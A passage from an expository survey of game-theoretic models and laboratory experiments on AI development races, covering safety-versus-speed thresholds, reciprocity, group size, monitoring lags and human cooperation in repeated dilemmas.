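In simulated populations of 100, Always Unsafe was dominant at p_r = 0.6, while the two rules that start Safe were dominant at p_r = 0.9. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce safety in a short race only in the dilemma zone, because enforcing it when p_r is below 0.33 would lower the teams' payoffs.

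That conclusion depends on averaging payoffs over rounds, which gives a team a higher payoff for winning the same prize sooner. Averaging is appropriate if teams can immediately start another race of equal value. If the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, two Safe teams do better than two Unsafe ones at any risk above zero. The threshold for imitation then becomes 67%, regardless of the speed advantage.

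The model also assumes that if an Unsafe leader suffers a disaster, its Safe rival wins nothing. In a real race with a private disaster, the slower team might still finish and collect the prize. The threshold for imitation would then be (3s − 1)/(3s + 2), or 54% instead of 78% at s = 1.5. A Safe team can therefore gain a lot from a rival's disaster if the prize remains intact.

### Why copying does little in a short race

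Tit-for-tat hardly changes these results. Suppose a tit-for-tat team races against an Always Unsafe one over 100 steps. After the first round, the tit-for-tat team has completed 1 step and its rival 1.5. It then plays Unsafe too, so it falls no further behind but never catches up. The rival finishes after about 67 rounds, a third of a round ahead of the tit-for-tat team, and takes the whole prize.

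Apart from a little market income, the tit-for-tat team does no better than an Always Safe team that is still 33 steps from the finish. Both rules therefore have the same threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). In this race, the gain from the first breach lasts until the finish, where it is worth the entire prize, whereas a breach in the repeated prisoner's dilemma brings a gain only once.

Inspection doesn't change the thresholds in a short race either, because an Unsafe team that is caught loses its market income but keeps its lead. Han and colleagues got the same result when they extended the penalty to later rounds. Inspection would have much more effect if the inspector could take away the team's lead or disqualify it.

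The three rules also leave out an obvious way to cheat, which is to play Safe for 99 steps and Unsafe on the last. A team that did this would finish a third of a round before a Safe rival and win the whole prize, with a disaster risk of under 1% even at p_r = 0.9. A rival playing tit-for-tat would have no chance to respond. So even above the 78% threshold, restraint lasts only because the model doesn't let teams use this rule.

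*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a later version of the game. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the leader at the end wins the prize and only the winner risks losing everything. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes the final sprint harder to time. A company moves forward 1 step when it plays Safe and 1.5 steps when it plays Unsafe.

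Copying the rival's moves has little effect in this version too. With the payoffs from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, an Always Unsafe player does better against an Always Safe rival than it would if both played safe, as long as the maximum disaster risk is below 51.5%. Against a tit-for-tat rival, the threshold is 50.2%.

A player can gain from a late breach even when the ending is hidden, because the first five rounds are certain to be played. Suppose the disaster risk is proportional to the share of Unsafe rounds, and a player stays Safe for four rounds and is Unsafe from then on. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, it can expect a payoff of about 64 against a tit-for-tat rival, compared with 59 if both always stay Safe. The four Safe rounds reduce its average risk to less than half the maximum, but it still takes the lead and wins the whole prize.

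### Why copying matters in a long race

In a long race, the market income per round matters more than the prize. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, the income adds up to the prize after 2,500 rounds. The following thresholds apply when W is much larger than 2,500 and nobody inspects.

| Comparison | Disaster probability required |
|---|---|
| Always Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe | 64% |
| Two Safe teams earn more than two Unsafe teams | 50% |
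| Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe | 25% |

An Always Unsafe team earns 2.4 in every round against an Always Safe rival. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 2.4 in the first round and 2 in each later round. The tit-for-tat team loses a little in the first round, which hardly matters in a long race, and then also earns 2 per round. Retaliation works here because the teams divide the income again in every round, and a lead from earlier rounds doesn't entitle a team to a larger share.

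However, the model's payoffs overstate how much copying helps. A tit-for-tat team facing an Always Unsafe rival plays Unsafe in nearly every round, so by the model's description it should face nearly the full risk of disaster, but the payoff formula assigns it none. Including that risk raises the threshold for tit-for-tat from 25% to 50%, the same point at which restraint becomes better for both teams. Han and colleagues find the same shift when they let one team's disaster wipe out its rival's earnings as well.

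The correction affects their policy advice. Between 25% and 50%, the published thresholds imply that reciprocity keeps teams Safe even though both would earn more by being Unsafe, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range. This reason for encouraging it disappears if tit-for-tat teams bear the risk of their own Unsafe moves. Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

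### Races with more than two teams

The supplement to *To regulate or not* extends the model to N teams. A tit-for-tat team stays Safe only if every team was Safe in the previous round. In a short race, the threshold at which all playing Safe is better for the teams than all playing Unsafe remains 1 − 1/s, because the N teams split the prize equally in either case.

The threshold for imitation rises. A Safe team receives B/N if all the others are Safe and nothing if even one is Unsafe. An Unsafe team shares the prize only with the other Unsafe teams, so it gets all of it, a half, a third and so on down to 1/N, depending on how many there are. If each of these cases is equally likely, imitation favours Safe when

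p_r > 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

With two teams, the part in brackets is 1.5 and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(3s).

| Number of teams (s = 1.5) | Mutual restraint is better above | Imitation favours Safe above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain an Unsafe team, which then wins. They write in the main text that the zone in which imitation favours Safe disappears as teams are added, but under the formula it only shrinks towards zero.

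Even these figures may overstate the case for Safe play. With five teams, the formula puts the chance that a Safe team's four rivals are all Safe at one in five. If each rival chose independently with even odds, that chance would be one in sixteen, and the threshold would rise from 94% to 98%.

In a long race without inspection, by contrast, the threshold for tit-for-tat is c/b for any number of teams, again ignoring tit-for-tat's own disaster risk. The threshold at which mutual restraint becomes better is Nc/b, because more teams divide the same income while each still pays the full cost of safety. At c = 1 and b = 6, this second threshold rises from 33% with two teams to 83% with five.

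In a short race, these thresholds barely change if a disaster hits all teams, since a Safe team that loses to an Unsafe one has earned little that a disaster could destroy. But this counts only earnings from the race. Companies and states also have wealth from before it, and if a disaster could destroy that too, they would have another reason for restraint.

### A race with no finish line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in a race with no finish line, where each firm has ongoing profits it could lose. They wrote after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for firms to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. They ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

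At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk per unit of time, called the hazard, may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up.

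A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α > β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. A firm that paces (the Safe action) keeps level with the threshold, and one that races (the Unsafe action) moves at full speed.

The result depends on how the hazard compares with two differences in profit growth. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard, so pacing is better for both if the hazard is larger than this gain. If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it remains ahead. Slowing is worthwhile if the hazard is larger than the growth given up.

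| Hazard | Equilibria if firms respond only to current positions |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| between the two values | racing and pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing; racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium |

If the hazard grows with distance, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it is widest when each firm loses most from its rival's progress.

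Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. To see what reciprocity contributes, suppose instead that each firm had to choose one speed for ever, starting level with the threshold, and that the hazard above it was a constant 0.9. The row firm's payoffs, relative to its initial rate of profit, would be:

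| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| **Firm races** | 0.42 | 0.34 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race. Pacing becomes an equilibrium when each firm can see the other speed up and respond, for example with grim trigger. A firm that speeds up then gets 0.34 instead of 0.40, because its rival responds before the firm can build a lead. In a model with rounds, the firm would first get the temptation payoff for one round.

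The firms can sustain pacing without grim trigger by following a rule based only on their current positions. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while a leader close enough to the threshold may pause until its rival or safety catches up. When the firms are level with each other and with safety, both pace.

This recovery works only near the threshold. With the numbers above, tied firms pause if their capability is less than about 0.06 units above the threshold, a distance that two racing firms cover in an eighth of a time unit. If they are further above it, the lost growth and continued risk while they wait for safety outweigh the benefit of pausing, so they race for ever, although they would have paced if they had started level with safety.

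Both firms can sometimes earn even more by taking turns than by pacing, but they then spend their time above the safety threshold. If the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which one firm races while the other waits, and then they swap.

### Patience, rivals and delay

A longer horizon encourages restraint less here than in the folk theorem. The race has no last date. Greater patience favours pacing only if the hazard rises with distance above safety, because patient firms care more about the higher hazards later in the race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, even very patient firms cannot keep pacing forever, because a firm can always earn more by racing.

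Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping level with safety. If the hazard is constant, fast enough safety research removes the racing equilibrium, because the upper cutoff falls towards zero as g approaches 1. With α = 2 and a hazard of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.55. If the hazard instead rises slowly enough in proportion to the distance above safety, racing remains an equilibrium however close the pace of safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

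Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. Their payoffs suggest that if each additional rival's progress reduced a firm's profit growth by another β, the lower cutoff with N firms would fall to (1 − g)(α − (N − 1)β), because racing would bring each firm less growth once all the others raced too. More rivals would then make pacing easier to sustain, as long as every firm responded to a breach immediately. More rivals have the opposite effect in the N-team race for a prize, where one early breach decides who wins.

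Real firms don't see one another's progress immediately. In a further version, a new model becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that breaks away can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival then races for ever. With the earlier numbers and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium is:

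| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.20 time units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 time units |
| 1.0 or more | any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm does not benefit from breaking away even if its rival never responds, so the firms don't need to monitor each other. Below 0.5, monitoring does not help. Between these values, restraint depends on how soon each firm can discover a breach. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten that delay.

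The model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how the hazard changes above it. If they disagree, one might see a breach in what the other considers safe progress. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they might not pace even when the hazard is far too high for everyone else. If they also cared about losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### One prize and no later rounds

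In other models, each firm decides once how fast to go, and the race ends when one firm wins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives goes up.

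In a simple contest model, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. If one of two equal firms goes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%, because it already accounts for half the total. For one of ten equal firms, the rise is about 0.9%. Each firm in the larger group therefore gains more from shifting resources out of safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

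For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, and the winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 50. If two firms race, each can expect 0.8 × 5 − 10 = −6. A firm that stays out while its rival races can expect −10, so it does better to race. If neither races, both get 0, and a firm that raced alone could expect −2, so neither gains by starting a race. The game is therefore a stag hunt. The equilibrium in which both race is risk-dominant, because a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or stay out expects to lose 4 by racing and 5 by staying out.

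Once the rival is racing, the disaster does not affect the firm's choice, because the expected loss from it is 10 whether or not the firm joins. A larger prize, however, gives the firm more reason to join. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, so a larger hazard encourages restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where firms choose when to invest. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by it. This happens because of two conditions together: a catastrophe would hurt all the firms, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing.

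*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting, the risk that one developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. This helps to distinguish the possible remedies. Legal liability makes a developer pay for the risk it imposes, while sharing the prize weakens the contest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the two remedies complement each other. In the two-firm example, a firm would gain nothing by joining its rival's race if each got half the prize whoever won. Liability seems the weaker remedy against the worst disasters, because it works only if a court and a solvent developer survive them.

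Without later rounds, a firm can't reward rivals for restraint or punish them for racing, but it may be able to commit itself in advance. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm in the model can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A government project that puts safety before speed can have a similar effect on private firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in markets with few firms they may also reduce the risk of doom, so limiting computing power does not always make the race safer.

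A race for one prize can have many rounds before the finish, but repetition does not necessarily help the rivals cooperate. In Root's models of the United States and China, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike both strengthen competitive incentives and make the rivalry less stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying each side's research slows the race during development but destabilizes it near the end, when one side may be about to break out. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, which has no finish, learning about a rival's progress earlier never makes pacing harder to sustain.

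## Laboratory experiments on repeated dilemmas

Experimenters test these theories by paying people to play repeated dilemmas. A session usually contains many matches, each with a new partner, so participants have time to learn the game. The games in this section leave out the lead, the prize and the disaster of the race models, so the results show how far threats and rewards alone sustain restraint between people.

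### Known and random endings

Players in an open-ended match have future payoffs at stake, and they also play more rounds on average than players in a single-round game. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) separated these effects. In half of the sessions, a public die roll after each round decided whether the match continued, with a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, participants knew in advance that the match would last one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the random matches. Dal Bó paired participants so that no two met in more than one match and nobody's choices could affect how their later partners behaved.

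People chose Safe 9% of the time when they played only once and 38% of the time at δ = 0.75. They also chose Safe more often in matches with a random end than in matches with a known end and the same expected length. This difference was already present in the first round, before anyone had seen their partner's choice. In the last round of a known-length match, people chose Safe about as rarely as in a one-shot game. They seem to have partly understood the effect of a deadline from the start, and experience reinforced that understanding. Participants in the known-length matches began by choosing Safe more than 20% of the time and learned to play Unsafe, while in some of the random-length treatments they learned to play Safe.

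Dal Bó also used two similar payoff tables, both with T = 100 points and S = 10. The first had R = 65 and P = 35, which puts the grim-trigger threshold at 0.54. The second had R = 75 and P = 45, which puts it at 0.45. At δ = 0.5, restraint is therefore an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players chose Safe in under 3% of outcomes in the first game and almost 19% in the second. The difference was in the direction theory predicts, but mutual restraint was rare even where it was an equilibrium. This is likely because the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67 in both games, so at δ = 0.5 starting with Safe was a poor choice against an unknown partner.

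Matches of two or four rounds leave little time for restraint to decline. Dal Bó cites four earlier experiments with matches of exactly ten rounds, in which people often played Safe in the early rounds and did so less and less towards the end. This pattern looks more like the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which there is a small chance of meeting a reciprocator, than like backward induction. Andreoni and Miller's test of that model also supports it. They told participants the probability that their opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and Duffy and colleagues report that people cooperated more when that probability was higher.

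### How experience changes the effect of δ

In the first experiments with random endings, the continuation probability, δ, seemed to have little effect on whether people started with Safe. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had 121 people play a single match at each of three values of δ. The share who started with Safe rose only from 19% at the lowest value to 36% at the highest. In their second study, with 252 people and 12 versions of the dilemma, the share was 18% at the lowest value, 37% at the middle one and 29% at the highest. In both studies, the opponent was really the experimenter, following a fixed rule, and participants' pay was not proportional to their points.

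In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette reanalysed 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers published after Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment. Each person had played at least seven matches without a change in conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how payoffs and the continuation probability δ affected first-round choices at different levels of experience, then used the estimates to predict first-round choices in the 1978 game.

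| Share starting with Safe | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for the first match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first match, people barely respond to the horizon. By the fifteenth, people in short matches have mostly stopped playing Safe, while those in long matches have mostly adopted it. The estimates for the fifteenth match come from 1,030 people instead of 2,415, because many experiments stopped earlier. Experiments by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both supplied 73% of the survey's participants, but the two got the same main results from other researchers' data alone.

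This result makes the laboratory evidence harder to apply to an arms race. The strong effect of δ appears only among people who have played the same game many times with different partners, and governments don't get that practice. They are closer to participants in a first match, who often start with Safe but hardly adjust to how long the match is likely to last.

The effect of experience also depends on whether restraint is an equilibrium. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 matches. Where no equilibrium supported restraint, Safe play declined with experience and settled at a low level. Restraint did not always become common even where it was an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that people cooperate at high rates only when cooperation is very robust to doubt about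 what the partner will do.

Vespa and colleagues put numbers on this doubt, using the survey's data on 996 people in 18 treatments who had already played at least 15 matches. They sorted the treatments by the confidence in a grim-trigger rival that restraint requires, which is below 50% where restraint is risk-dominant. Their estimates for three levels are:

| Confidence needed in the rival | Safe in the first round | Safe in later rounds |
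|---|---|---|
| 4% | 85% | 87% |
| 33% | 50% | 37% |
| 69% | 24% | 16% |

Safe play was consistently low when the confidence needed to justify it was above 50%, the risk-dominance threshold. Below 50%, Safe play increased as the confidence needed fell, but even at 33%, only half of experienced players started with Safe.

People may reach these patterns without calculating anything. Schaefer simulated pairs of simple programs that learn by trial and error which move earns more, and compared their cooperation rates with those of the people in the survey's data. The correlations were consistently above 0.8. This makes it less surprising that risk dominance predicts the behaviour of participants who have presumably never heard of it, though it doesn't prove that people learn the way the programs do.

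### A rival with no secrets

If doubt about the rival keeps people from playing Safe, they should follow the equilibrium threshold once that doubt is gone. Duffy and colleagues told participants that they were playing a computer that used grim trigger, tested them on what this meant, and showed them the computer's next move before each choice. With payoffs of T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the best plan was to play Safe in every round if δ was above 0.5 and Unsafe in every round if it was below. Each person played 24 matches, four at each of six values of δ.

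The participants were 100 students online, 149 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and 101 students in a laboratory, who played longer matches. In the first student group, the share of first-round choices that were Safe rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the survey's estimates that, among people playing other people, the share would rise from 16% to 63% over the same range, even after 25 matches. Knowing the rival's rule thus seems to have made people respond more to the horizon.

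Participants still fell well short of the best plan. At δ = 0.85, where always playing Safe was clearly best, the laboratory students started with Unsafe in 22% of matches. At δ = 0.4, where Safe was a mistake, over half of the participants in the two online groups started with it. Only six of the 350 people made the best choice in every round of every match. Neither distrust nor kindness towards the opponent can easily explain these mistakes, because the opponent was a predictable machine. When two people fail to sustain restraint, at least some of the failure may therefore be unrelated to what they think of each other.

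In one mistake that bears directly on the theory of open-ended races, many participants played Safe for several rounds and then switched to Unsafe, apparently because they guessed that the match was about to end. The chance of another round never changed, so if Safe was right in the first round, it was right in every round. One student switched this way repeatedly at δ = 0.85, where a match lasts between six and seven rounds on average. In a six-round match, the student switched in the last round and earned 495 points, compared with 450 for playing Safe throughout. In a 15-round match, the student switched in round 6, was punished for the remaining nine rounds, and earned 765 points instead of 1,125.

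Only 22% of the online students, 31% of the Mechanical Turk workers and 25% of the laboratory students never switched from Safe to Unsafe in this way. Some of the switches were probably mistakes by people who also made other errors. But switching became more common with practice in both online groups, rising from 10% to 14% of matches among the students and from 8% to 12% among the workers. It was also not confined to people who had trouble with the task. Those who scored above the median on a test of careful reasoning became less likely to play Safe as a match went on, while low scorers showed no consistent change.

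These participants seem to have believed in a last round that did not exist. Rivals in a long race might do the same if they start to feel that the end is due, whatever the actual odds.

### Two, four and ten players

The clearest test of group size comes from a game by Vespa and colleagues in which one Unsafe player is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for everyone else. When playing Safe costs $9 a round and δ = 0.75, a player needs to be 33% confident that a single rival will also play Safe, or 69% confident in each of three rivals. When playing Safe costs $1, the confidence needed in each rival is 33% with four players and 69% with ten.

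Students at the University of Pittsburgh played 20 matches. Each treatment had 60 participants, except the low-cost four-player treatment, which had 72. The table covers the last five matches.

| Players | Cost of playing Safe | Safe in round 1 | Safe in later rounds | Later rounds in which all of a player's rivals were Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 4% | 1% | 0% |
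| 4 | $1 | 79% | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | $1 | 36% | 18% | 0% |

When a failed attempt at restraint cost $9, moving from two players to four almost eliminated restraint. The full difference was visible in round 1, since by the end of the session groups of four rarely attempted restraint. When the cost was $1, groups of four started well, but their Safe play fell by about half after the first round. Restraint in a larger group can therefore fail at the start or later, and the cost of a failed attempt seems to affect which happens.

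The pairs at $9 and the groups of four at $1 show the same pattern. Both need 33% confidence in each rival, and they played Safe about equally often in later rounds, at 45% and 41%. The pairs had started at 50%, and the groups of four, for whom trying Safe cost only $1, had started at 79%. Vespa and colleagues conclude that their measure of doubt is better at predicting whether restraint lasts than whether people attempt it.

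Most of the gap between pairs and groups of four came from experience. In the first round of the first match, 43% of people in pairs and 29% in groups of four chose Safe, a gap of 14 percentage points that later widened to 47. People also adapted when the group size changed halfway through a session. After a move from four players to two, first-round Safe play jumped immediately from 18% to 60% and stayed there. After a move from two to four, the restraint people had learned in pairs carried over at first, with Safe play still at 60% in the first match, but it fell to 17% by the tenth.

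Experiments framed as markets give similar results. The players are firms that choose prices or output, and restraint means keeping prices high. According to Vespa and colleagues, studies including *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) show that collusion becomes less likely as firms are added, often as soon as there are more than two. Most of these markets had a finite horizon, so in theory collusion should have unravelled with any number of firms. Dal Bó notes that in 1963 Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had already found some cooperation in markets with two firms but none in markets with three.

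These results do not show that larger groups always do worse. Vespa and colleagues used a game in which a single breach eliminates the benefit of restraint, much as in a race where one firm can take everything. Theory predicts a different effect of group size in games where each Safe player adds to the benefit of all the others, and their design does not test that prediction.

### What happens after a breach

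The same experiment recorded how players responded to the previous round, which can be used to estimate how often they return to restraint. The table shows how likely a player was to choose Safe in the next round, again using data from the last five matches.

| What happened in the previous round | 2 players, $9 | 4 players, $1 | 10 players, $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player and all rivals were Safe | 98% | 99% | did not occur |
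| The player was Safe but a rival was Unsafe | 32% | 52% | 74% |
| The player was Unsafe while all rivals were Safe | 15% | 26% | did not occur |
| The player and at least one rival were Unsafe | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Once both players in a pair had chosen Safe, they nearly always kept choosing it, and the same was true of Unsafe. When only one player chose Unsafe, the other usually switched to Unsafe in response, but about a third chose Safe again.

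However, restraint returns only if both players choose Safe. If each chooses independently at the rates in the table, both are Safe in the round after a one-sided breach only about 5% of the time (0.32 × 0.15). Both are Unsafe 58% of the time, and otherwise one is Safe and the other Unsafe again. With δ = 0.75, the pair returns to mutual restraint before the match ends in about 6% of cases, or about 1% if both are already playing Unsafe. These figures are rough because they average over people who may follow very different rules, but they suggest that in short matches most pairs never return to mutual restraint after a breach. Both players' reluctance is an obstacle, and the player who committed the breach is even less likely than the injured player to return to Safe.

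Individual patience achieved little in groups of ten. Three quarters of the players who had chosen Safe in a failed round tried it again, at a cost of only $1, but in the last five matches none of them saw all nine rivals do the same. In groups of four, where the cost was $9, nobody who had chosen Safe in a failed round tried it again in the next.

A return to Safe is also hard to interpret, because players make it even when an offer of peace would have no purpose. The grim-trigger computer of Duffy and colleagues never goes back to Safe after a breach, yet 52% of the online students, 54% of the workers and about 60% of the laboratory students went back at least once after their own breach. Some may have been checking that the computer followed the rule described in the instructions, and others may have lost track. In a match between two people, the rival or an observer could easily mistake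 the same move for a deliberate attempt to rebuild trust.

People also cooperate less when they cannot see clearly whether another player has defected. Dal Bó reports that when Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette gave players only a noisy public signal of one another's moves, cooperation fell as the noise increased, as theory predicts.

### Adding a chance to talk

All of these dilemmas offer only two moves per round, so they give no evidence on small violations or on punishments harsher than Unsafe, both of which matter a great deal in the theory of larger action sets. In one experiment, Vespa and colleagues added communication to the version in which restraint had failed most completely, with four players and a cost of $9. Each group could exchange free-form messages before every match in the second half of the session.

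Without messages, players chose Safe in 4% of first rounds and 1% of later rounds. When they could send one another non-binding messages in advance, they chose Safe in 99% of first rounds and 81% of later rounds. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that players in the silent groups failed to choose Safe because they doubted the others, rather than because they preferred Unsafe.

Talk had much less effect when the incentives were weaker. Vespa and colleagues repeated the test with δ = 0.5, where grim trigger is only just an equilibrium. Groups that could talk chose Safe in 30% of first rounds but only 4% of later ones. Many people evidently agreed to hold back, or at least tried to, but the arrangement collapsed almost immediately. This suggests that a hotline or a summit can help rivals in a race a good deal if each side already stands to gain from keeping an agreement, but probably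 won't help for long otherwise. The laboratory groups had an easier task than most governments, though, because they could see after each round whether everyone had complied.

The kind of coordination device also seems to matter. Dal Bó displayed a random number at the front of the room every ten seconds, which players could have used to coordinate their moves, as some versions of the folk theorem assume. He concluded from watching the sessions and talking to participants that they ignored the number.

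### Which rules do people follow?

Experimenters see people's moves but not their strategies. If two people play Safe throughout a match, each may be following Always Safe, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, and only their responses to a breach would show which. Matches at δ = 0.75 last four rounds on average, so they often end before those responses can reveal much.

Some researchers ask participants to choose a rule for the whole match. Montero-Porras and colleagues describe an experiment by Dal Bó and a co-author in which people who chose from a list preferred Always Unsafe, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and did not use win-stay lose-shift. They also cite conflicting work in which generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift matched how people made decisions. Choosing a rule from a list may be a different task from playing round by round.

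Other studies list a dozen or more rules and estimate which best fits each person's moves. This works only if the list contains the rules that people use. Duffy and colleagues found two habits that they say do not fit the existing classifications: breaching late to try to catch the last round, and returning to Safe after one's own breach. They mention a study that treated any Unsafe move after mutual restraint as an error in carrying out a plan, but their evidence suggests that such a move may be planned.

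Montero-Porras and colleagues tried to identify players' strategies without starting from a list of candidates. They recruited 188 people in Brussels to play a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Of these, 92 kept the same partner for 100 rounds, while the rest changed partners every round. Participants did not know exactly when the game would end. The researchers grouped them by what they had experienced, such as how often both players had been Safe, and then by how they had responded. They fitted a hidden Markov model to each group. This statistical model assumes that a person moves through a few unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities of choosing Safe or Unsafe after each kind of round.

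Reciprocity needs repeated play with the same rival as well as a long future. Among people with a fixed partner, the models resembled Always Safe, Always Unsafe, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Mutual restraint and mutual Unsafe play were the most common outcomes, and pairs tended to stay in whichever they had reached. Among people who changed partners, mutual Unsafe play dominated and the groups were harder to tell apart. The contrast was larger in an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs at δ = 0.9, summarised by Dal Bó, in which cooperation was 55% when partners stayed together and 6% when they changed after every round.

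We can be fairly confident that most people respond to what happened in the last round. In Vespa and colleagues' pairs, players who had just played Safe did so again 98% of the time if their partner had also played Safe, and 32% of the time if their partner had played Unsafe. It is much less certain which conditional rule any one person follows. Sorting people by experience makes this harder to determine, because a tit-for-tat player with a friendly partner and another with a hostile one end up in different groups, where the first may look like Always Safe and the second like Always Unsafe.

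Montero-Porras and colleagues warn that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture the behavior of people who are still learning the game. The warning applies less to sessions with dozens of short matches, because people can learn from one match to the next. It applies fully to a single short match between newcomers, the laboratory setting that most resembles two governments at the start of a race.

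## Laboratory experiments on races

Experimenters have also built games in which one player can pull ahead, there is a prize at the end, or weapons accumulate from round to round. These experiments are far rarer than those on plain dilemmas, and each has its own rules, so their results are hard to pool.

### Two companies and a prize

The experiment closest to the race models is the one by Fernández Domingos and Han. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, matched them in pairs, and asked each person to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. After each round, the players saw each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress. The steps and the stopping rule were the ones already described: 1 step for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. (Researchers have since set language models the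 same task.)

Each round was a Deadlock game with payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6 points, so Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival did. The prize was 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 points each.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

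The main analysis includes 338 of the 471 people recruited. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

### Little response to the danger

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected participants to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. They measured this attitude beforehand by asking participants to choose among six gambles.

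The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. Given the sample sizes, this result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of ten percentage points or more. Participants who had picked the riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. Their original model had not predicted this behaviour, and their revised model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk. The new group did play Unsafe more often, at 64%. In the analysed sample, a simple comparison of participants' averages finds this difference only just statistically significant, but the comparison treats partners as if they had not influenced each other. The difference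 is no longer significant in regressions that allow for the pairing and adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

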